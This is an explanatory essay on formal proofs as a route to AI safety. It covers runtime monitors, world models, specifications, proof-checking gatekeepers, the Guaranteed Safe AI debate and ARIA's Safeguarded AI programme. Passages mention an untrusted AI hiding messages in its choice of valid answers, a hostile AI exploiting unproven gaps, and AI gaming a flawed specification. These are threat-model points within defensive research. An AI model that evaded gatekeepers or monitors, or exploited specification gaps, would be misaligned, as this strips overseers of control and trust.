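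If engineers know that the unmodelled inflow never exceeds 0.3, they can prevent the overflow by subtracting 0.3 from the permitted inflow. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe fallback only when the deviation from the model has a known limit. Guarantees about what happens between measurements also require such a limit. Without one, a monitor can detect deviations only when it measures.

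The fallback also has to work on the faulty machine. With the worn cart-pole motor from an earlier section, a push from rest changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.015 radians per second in one step, while the model predicts 0.29. A monitor would detect this mismatch after 0.02 seconds. But if the pole is already leaning by 0.05 radians, no fallback can keep it from falling, because any fallback has to use the same motor.

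The racing car would be harder to protect. At full speed it travels 24 centimetres between scans, most of the 30 centimetres of clearance that the proof guarantees. LiDAR is also its only way of sensing where it is, so a monitor would have to use the faulty scan to decide whether a gap in the wall is real. The monitor could compare the scan with earlier ones, since walls don't suddenly open, but the car has to expect new openings at corners, where the missing rays caused crashes in simulation.

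## Can proofs of this kind make more general AI systems safe?

The racing car's proof covered one sensor and seven seconds of driving, and reflections from shiny surfaces violated its assumptions. Some researchers still want similar guarantees for AI systems with far broader abilities, including systems more intelligent than people.

### Proof as a condition for running AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. In this plan, neural networks do the learning, AI rewrites what they have learned as ordinary program code with a proof attached, and the hardware blocks any code without one. VIPER did something similar on a tiny scale by turning a Pong network into a decision tree that Z3 could check.

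The plan relies on small proof checkers like those in the previous section, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of advanced AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find.

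This is correct for a computer with known rules, because checking every state is itself a proof. But such a proof may be far too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof is not evidence of a flaw. The argument also does not cover the effects of the computer's outputs on the outside world, because proofs about those effects need axioms that describe that world.

### The three parts of a guarantee

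*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a general framework. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the template from the first section, the world model is F and the specification is P.

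The table compares cart-pole with three of their examples.

| Task | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a cart-pole | Equations of motion | The pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical |
| Translating program code | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structure relates to disease | No sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins |
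| Stabilising the climate | How the climate responds to interventions | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. They consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. A sound proof about a small controller already reaches level 9, but its specification reaches only level 3 on a separate scale that goes up to 7. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties.

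Hatfield-Dodds (2024) points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for such verifiers. Instead of verifying the model itself, the proponents want a gatekeeper, a small program that lets a proposed action or piece of code through only if it comes with a valid proof. The gatekeeper resembles the shields from the section on safety, except that the untrusted AI has to supply the proof.

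An untrusted AI could still hide a message in its choice between several valid answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it, so it can send at most one bit of information.

### Modelling people and institutions

Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The equations for cart-pole come from physics, but nobody has equations like that for voters, companies or a person reading a chatbot's advice.

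Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is imprecise but can still be true.

This again means proving a property for a whole set of systems, and a verifier can prove less as the set grows. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the model allows a pedestrian to step into the road 2 metres ahead at any moment. Even if the car reacts instantly, no verifier can prove that it will avoid a collision at more than about 20 kilometres per hour. A proof for higher speeds needs a model that rules out some things pedestrians could do, and that model may be wrong.

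The problem is worse for conversation, because if the model allows a listener to react to any sentence in any way, no sentence is provably harmless. Ammann accepts this and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann prefers to use it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that requires such a model. But a safety proof has to cover everything that could follow from every permitted action, which is more than an AI has to predict to carry out its own plan. The AI's model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can inspect.

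They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Ivanov and colleagues could trace the racing car's crashes to a particular assumption about its laser sensor. If they had relied on test drives in hallways without shiny surfaces, they would have made the same assumption without stating it.

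### Probabilities instead of certainty

Some critics took the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, replied that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how doubts about the model enter such a limit. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

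(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee for a 500-step cart-pole run is only 61 percent. A 99 percent guarantee requires an ε of about 1 in 50,000. The formula doesn't provide a way to establish such a small number, which has to come from measurements or test runs, with the limitations described in earlier sections.

The proponents also want monitors and backup controllers like those in the previous section. A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. Hatfield-Dodds therefore went too far in a comment on Ammann's post, which called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, the monitor's alarm may come too late, as with the overflowing water tank.

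### Measuring the starting state

A proof covers the real system only if the system starts in one of the states the proof assumes. Critics doubt that anyone can measure the relevant parts of the world well enough, especially in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

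For many machines, a rough measurement is enough, because a proof can cover a box of starting states. But in an unstable system, a small initial error grows, as it did with the two cart-poles that received the same pushes. Ammann therefore limits the approach to systems that are not mainly chaotic.

One critique is that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann proposes proving the simpler claim that the virus can't infect people. A computer could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

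The shortcut avoids simulating a body, but it works only if the model includes every way a pathogen can enter a cell. It also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could pass.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. An alternative is to forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a large model's beliefs. Engineers can also use a measurable substitute for harm, but one that works well in ordinary conditions may fail once a capable system searches for the best way to satisfy it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law.

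Their main reply is to specify less. Formally defining what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image is hard, but it is easier to require that the whole car not hit anyone. They also list properties that don't involve the concept of harm, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right password.

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much a safety claim can narrow. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said that it would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro later explained, in a comment on Ammann's post, that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and a gatekeeper would block all others.

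Proving that the machine keeps to the list is much more feasible, but the board must still judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, alone or in combination. The 2024 framework was more ambitious than a list, because in its example an AI agent verifies that the risk from each sequence is below a set limit.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. This criticism is fair to the literature as a whole, though Hatfield-Dodds notes that the two arguments often come from different people. Ammann claims only that many narrow applications could together make society safer, for example by protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the full title of the 2023 paper,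 which calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into the idea. Dalrymple was the first director of its programme, and Ammann is the current one. ARIA originally aimed to end the programme with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain where AI would control a system or support decisions about it.

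*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine teams working on safety guarantees for such applications. ARIA had planned to follow this £5.4 million funding round with another worth £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024), but later dropped the second round. The first-round projects can run to their scheduled end.

ARIA also cancelled a part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of these skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this part to software tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only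 behind gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects, and is due to end in 2027. According to ARIA's programme website, *Safeguarded AI*, one of the earlier teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with companies on AI tools. As of December 2026, ARIA has not reported a verified AI controller in use on any real task.

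The programme has scaled back its work on physical systems before it could answer the critics' main question, whether anyone can write a good enough world model of such systems. ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, so the change doesn't show that such a controller is impossible.

That question largely doesn't arise in cybersecurity, because the rules of a programming language are known exactly, like the rules of checkers. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered the software and did not show that the helicopter would fly safely.

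### What AI-written proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet write proofs well enough for their plan to work, but they expected that it soon would. They were largely right, since AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of hard theorems.

Progress on software is less even. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026), a seminar announcement, cautions that the techniques behind the most impressive mathematical proofs do not carry over directly to software.

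Even so, the objection that proofs take too much expert labour is much weaker than in 2023. The same skills could help with controllers. An AI could propose a Lyapunov function for a system too complicated for a person to analyse, and a verifier could check it, so no one would have to trust the AI's answer.

Better provers help much less with the objections about models and specifications. An AI may prove within seconds that a pendulum of 0.15 kg is stable, but the real pendulum still falls if it weighs 0.26 kg, so somebody has to weigh it.

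A flawed specification can become more dangerous as AI gets better at meeting it. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes the problem. Nobody knows how many such requirements are needed to specify "cause no harm", and a powerful AI may find a gap that people have missed.

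AI can also help find those gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to produce cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Ammann wants AI assistants to help write world models too, but in a form that human experts can read and check, so that an AI's mistakes or deception don't end up in the assumptions of its own safety proof. The Ammann plan of 2026 accepts that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which its critics had already identified as the problem. The two sides still disagree about whether people, even with AI's help, can get those right for the systems that worry them most.
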